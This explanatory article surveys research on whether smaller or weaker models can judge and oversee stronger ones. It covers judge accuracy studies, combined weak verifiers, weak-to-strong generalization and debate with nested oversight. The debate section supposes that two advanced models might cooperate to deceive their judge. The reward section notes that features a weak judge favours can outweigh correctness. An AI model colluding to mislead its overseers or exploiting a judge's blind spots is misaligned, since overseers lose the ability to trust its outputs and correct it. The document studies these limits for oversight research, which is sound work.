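A smaller model can judge a larger one well when mistakes are easy to find, but it often misses the mistakes of a more capable model. Small judges have picked out good answers from models many times their size in some experiments, but in others even large judges have accepted most of a strong model's errors. The story-writing experiments suggest that a judge larger than the policy can improve training, but they don't show whether a smaller one is good enough for other tasks.

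### Is judging easier than answering?

One view is that a small judge can be enough because judging an answer is easier than producing one. Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,633 takes many trial divisions, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar argument about long chains of reasoning, where the writer has to find a sequence of deductions that leads to the conclusion, while the judge only has to check that each step is valid. If each of eight steps could go ten ways, there are 100 million possible sequences, but the judge has only eight steps to check.

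A model may also be able to recognize a fact that it can't recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares language models to people, for whom recalling a name is a different task from picking it out of a list. A model that answers a question has to produce a sequence of tokens, while a judge may only have to choose between "true" and "false". The paper also notes that models can prefer a stronger model's answers to their own even when they can't write answers as good.

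The opposing view is that a judge has to understand what it reads, so it needs about as much capacity as the writer. Hugging Face guessed this in 2022, and *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found some support for it. The judges in that study tended to solve each problem themselves and compare the results, so a judge that got the problem wrong could reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections of correct answers contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. Judging could even be harder than writing, because the writer needs only one method it knows well, while the judge has to follow whichever method the writer chose.

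Whether a smaller model can judge a larger one depends on the task. Factorizations, Sudoku solutions and programs that come with good tests are easy to check, so a small judge can be enough for them, provided that it carries out the check. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 12 models logic problems in which checking a proposed solution takes much less work than finding one. The models still adopted the solutions supplied to them 93% to 100% of the time. The paper concludes that being able to check an answer doesn't mean a model will act on the check.

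Other flaws take expertise to spot. Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to use for a headache, and the policy recommends ibuprofen in a clear and friendly reply. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. A judge that hasn't learned this can't find the error just by reading the reply carefully. Larger models tend to have learned more facts, which fits the WorldPM result that size helped most with objective judgements.

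Matters of taste have no answer to look up or calculate. If two stories about a haunted lighthouse are both competent, the judge has to predict which one readers will prefer. Testing for correctness isn't enough in mathematics either. *Flood and Harvest* (2026), a theoretical study of machine-generated mathematics, proves that even a perfect proof checker doesn't reveal which valid statements are valuable. Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges helped in story writing, but caution that this doesn't show that judging is harder than writing.

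### Large solvers with small judges

OpenAI tested different pairings of solver and judge sizes early on, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models as solvers and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They trained a second model, the judge, to predict whether a solution reached the right final answer. For each test problem, the judge chose the best of 100 new solutions. This improved results about as much as making the solver 30 times larger.

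When the researchers varied the two sizes separately, a large solver with a small judge did significantly better than a small solver with a large judge. They suspected that the judge often relied on rough signs of a good solution instead of checking it thoroughly. This would fit another of their results, in which accuracy with a 6B judge rose as the pool grew to about 400 solutions and then began to fall, probably because larger pools contained more wrong solutions that could fool the judge.

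*TinyGSM* (2023) found the opposite on the same kind of problems, using much smaller models. A 125M solver with a 1.3B judge got 76.1% right, while a 1.3B solver with a 125M judge got 71.7%. Making the solver ten times larger improved its own accuracy by only about 6%, so the extra parameters were more useful in the judge. The best pairing therefore depends on how much each model still gains from size.

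Both experiments tested where to put a limited number of parameters, not whether a small judge can assess a larger model. *TinyGSM* gives more direct evidence on that question. A 1.3B solver reached 78.1% with a 350M judge that had trained only on a 350M model's solutions. The judge was useful even though it was about a quarter of the solver's size and had never trained on the solver's solutions. But school mathematics is a fairly easy case, since the problems need only elementary concepts and the training labels came from known answers.

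### Why stronger models' errors are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues ran a much broader test in 2025. They had 14 open models with 2B to 72B parameters, plus GPT-4o, each solve problems and judge solutions from all 15 models. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Each problem had a known answer, which the judges didn't see.

Wrong solutions from stronger solvers were much harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the newer Qwen3-32B. The comparison included only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap wasn't simply due to the two solvers failing on different problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, whereas a strong model might overlook one case early on and then reason consistently towards a wrong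 answer, which is much harder to notice.

Suppose half of each solver's solutions are right and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones. Out of 100 solutions from the 8B model, the judge accepts 45 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so 74% of the accepted solutions are right. Out of 100 from the 32B model, it accepts 45 right ones and about 42 wrong ones, so only 52% of the accepted solutions are right, barely better than the 50% from accepting everything.

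Judges that were better at solving problems were usually better at judging solutions too, but the benefit depended on the difficulty of the problem. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the 15 models solved a problem. A judge's score was the average of the share of right solutions it accepted and the share of wrong solutions it rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

| Problems | How often the models solved them | Effect of a more capable judge |
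|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% to 30% | Little improvement; in mathematics, judging levelled off at about 65% |
| Medium | 40% to 50% | Steady improvement |
| Easy | 80% to 90% | Steady improvement, then a steeper rise among the most capable judges |

They also compared GPT-4o with a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B. The small judge helped about as much as GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones and on solutions from strong models. But neither judge helped much in these cases, as filtering out the solutions a judge rejected raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. A developer who finds that a small judge matches a large one should therefore also check whether either improves the results.

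Similarity between the judge and the solver also matters. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine tasks and measured how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the solver's solutions overall. In the example above, this gain is 24 points for the 8B model and 2 for the 32B one. The gain was largest when the judge and solver came from different model families and smallest when a model judged its own solutions. Tasks in mathematics and logic benefited most.

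Larger judges were more accurate overall, mainly because they rejected fewer correct solutions. They weren't consistently better at rejecting wrong ones, and some accepted more of the wrong solutions from models in their own family. Recent models may have little to gain from judging their own solutions because they already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

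Judges from a different family did better in these results, whereas *RewardBench 2* found that PPO worked better with a reward model built from the policy's own checkpoint. The findings are compatible because Lu and colleagues filtered solutions from fixed solvers, while PPO changes the policy. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues used their judges to train a policy, and all their judges were prompted models without special training for the task.

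### Combining weak judges into a small one

Several imperfect judges together can be much better than one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 open reward models and prompted judges with 7B to 72B parameters. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver chose one. The table shows average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

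| How the answer was chosen | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4 |
| Most common answer | 72.2 |
| One reward model, the highest-ranked on RewardBench | 72.7 |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 87.7 |
| Perfect judge | 91.9 |

Plain averaging did badly because it gave good and bad judges the same influence. Weaver gives more weight to more accurate judges, and it estimates accuracy mostly from how often judges agree with each other. If two judges make independent errors and are each right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of answers. If each is right 60% of the time, they agree on only 52%. Weaver can therefore estimate each judge's accuracy by comparing agreement rates across many pairs. It needs only a few labelled questions to estimate how often the answers being judged are correct.

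Suppose a judge that is right 80% of the time accepts an answer, while two that are right 60% of the time reject it. A majority vote would reject the answer. If half of all answers are correct, though, the odds that this one is correct are

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 1.8$$

or about 64%, so the weighted vote accepts it. The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Judges that share a weakness, such as a preference for long answers, will appear more reliable than they are.

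Running 33 judges takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single 400M-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined scores. On graduate-level science questions, the small model kept about 98% of Weaver's performance while judging answers from a model about 175 times its size. They report that this cut the computation for judging by up to 99.97%. The saving is 97.3% in a comparison that also counts the computation for writing the answers.

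This is one of the strongest results for small judges, but it comes from a narrow test. The researchers trained the 400M model on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%, so the test questions resembled the training questions and the answers came from the same solver. The model may have learned which features tend to mark a wrong answer there, much as Cobbe and colleagues suspected of their judges. It also depended on the larger judges for its training labels. A developer could use such a model to cut the cost of scoring familiar tasks, but would have to test it again before using it on a new task or policy.

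### Why parameter count is a poor measure of the gap

Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, yet as a judge it accepted 83% of the smaller model's wrong solutions. Despite its size, the judge was probably the weaker of the two, since Qwen3 is a newer generation with better training.

Better training data can also help a smaller reward model outperform a larger one, as it did when Skywork's 1.7B model beat older models of up to 70B on average.

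The judge may also have help that the policy lacks. Given the correct answer, even a small model can check whether a response matches it. With a calculator, it doesn't need to be good at multiplication. Lean, a program rather than a language model, can reliably check a formal mathematical proof however large the model that wrote it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 8B can match the 70B version on some mathematics tests when a perfect judge chooses among its answers. But Lean can't process every proof, and no comparable checker exists for most requests to an assistant.

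Extra time can also help, since a judge can reason at length or, like DeepSeek-GRM, evaluate the same answer several times. A more useful measure than the judge's size is the share of this policy's errors that it catches with the tools and time it will have during training. Developers need to repeat this measurement as training proceeds because the policy's errors change.

### What happens if the judge stays weaker?

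A judge that misses most errors barely rewards the policy for avoiding them. Suppose accepted solutions get a reward of 1, rejected ones get 0, and the judge accepts 90% of right solutions. If it also accepts 32% of wrong ones, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Llama's, a right solution gets 0.58 more than a wrong one on average. If it accepts 83% of wrong ones, as with Qwen3's, the difference is 0.07. Any feature that makes the judge slightly more likely to accept an answer can then affect the reward more than correctness does.

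People could also struggle to judge a model more capable than they are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code was safe or did what the user wanted, so their preference labels would contain errors. A larger reward model trained on those labels might reproduce the errors.

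### Training a strong judge on weak labels

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested whether a strong model trained by a weak one has to copy its mistakes. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

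$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, then training the strong model on the weak model's labels recovers half the gap if it reaches 70%.

The strong models almost always did better than the weaker models that had labelled their data. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that reinforced the strong model's confident predictions even when they contradicted the labels. When the two models differed most in size, this raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly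 80%.

Reward modelling gave much weaker results. On the preference data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, 10% would mean an accuracy of 62%. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as the strong model began to copy the weak one's errors. First training the strong model to predict the text of the answers helped, but most of the gap remained. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for models more capable than people unless new methods improve it.

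A common explanation for the successes is that weak labels draw out what the strong model already learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it anything new. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies this idea mathematically with small networks. The same idea may explain why reward models did worse. Pretraining probably teaches a model to recognize a positive film review, but it may not teach it as clearly what a particular group of labelers prefers. Burns and colleagues warn that future models could be harder to supervise than their experiment suggests. Pretraining text contains many examples of human-level work, which may have made GPT-4's knowledge unusually easy to draw out.

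Newer methods have done much better on a small scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5B model to label chat preferences for a 4B model (Import AI, April 2026). Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then recovered 97% after a combined 800 hours of work. One of the agents' simpler methods recovered 68% by training the 4B model first on the half of the labels that the weak model was most confident about, and then on all of them.

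The 97% figure calls for caution because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their score each time, which made it easier to fit the test. When the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved accuracy by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect they hadn't drawn out enough of the larger model's knowledge. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also warns that weak-to-strong reward models can improve on familiar preference data without improving on other kinds of preferences.

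### Debate and oversight in stages

A weak judge may do better if strong models help it. In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers, and the weaker judge decides which is right after reading both sides. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well such methods work as the gap in ability grows. They had models of different strengths play debate and three other games in which a weaker model tries to oversee a stronger one. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from a public chatbot leaderboard. They calculated that at a gap of 400 points, where the stronger model wins about ten times for every loss, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 9.4% to 13.5% of the time in the other games. Wider gaps lowered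 these rates.

Debate did better partly because more capable debaters weren't noticeably better at misleading the judge, while more capable judges made better decisions. This held on three of the four sets of questions. On the fourth, ability made little difference for either group. The experiment assumed that the debaters compete, but two advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

The success rates already include the benefit of working in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises one that is slightly stronger, which then supervises the next. Each stage is easier than one large jump, but every stage has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 300-point advantage in the game against a model of equal general ability, and every extra point of general ability adds one point of skill. The chances of overseeing a model 400 points stronger are then:

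| Stages | Overseer's lead in each stage | Chance of success in each stage | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -100 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 100 | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |

Two stages are slightly better than one, but four are worse than either. Burns and colleagues tried a similar idea by passing labels through models of intermediate size. This helped with chess puzzles but not with reward models.

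A more practical option for current training is to use a small judge for most answers and a more reliable one for doubtful cases. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) studies judges that can accept an answer, reject it or pass it to a more expensive source that is always right. If the small judge costs one unit per answer and the expensive source costs 20, passing on a tenth of the answers brings the average cost to 3 units. But the small judge's confidence has to be low when it is likely to be wrong, and it may stay high for a convincing error from a strong policy. The method also needs a source more reliable than the small judge, and there may be none if the policy is more capable than every available judge.
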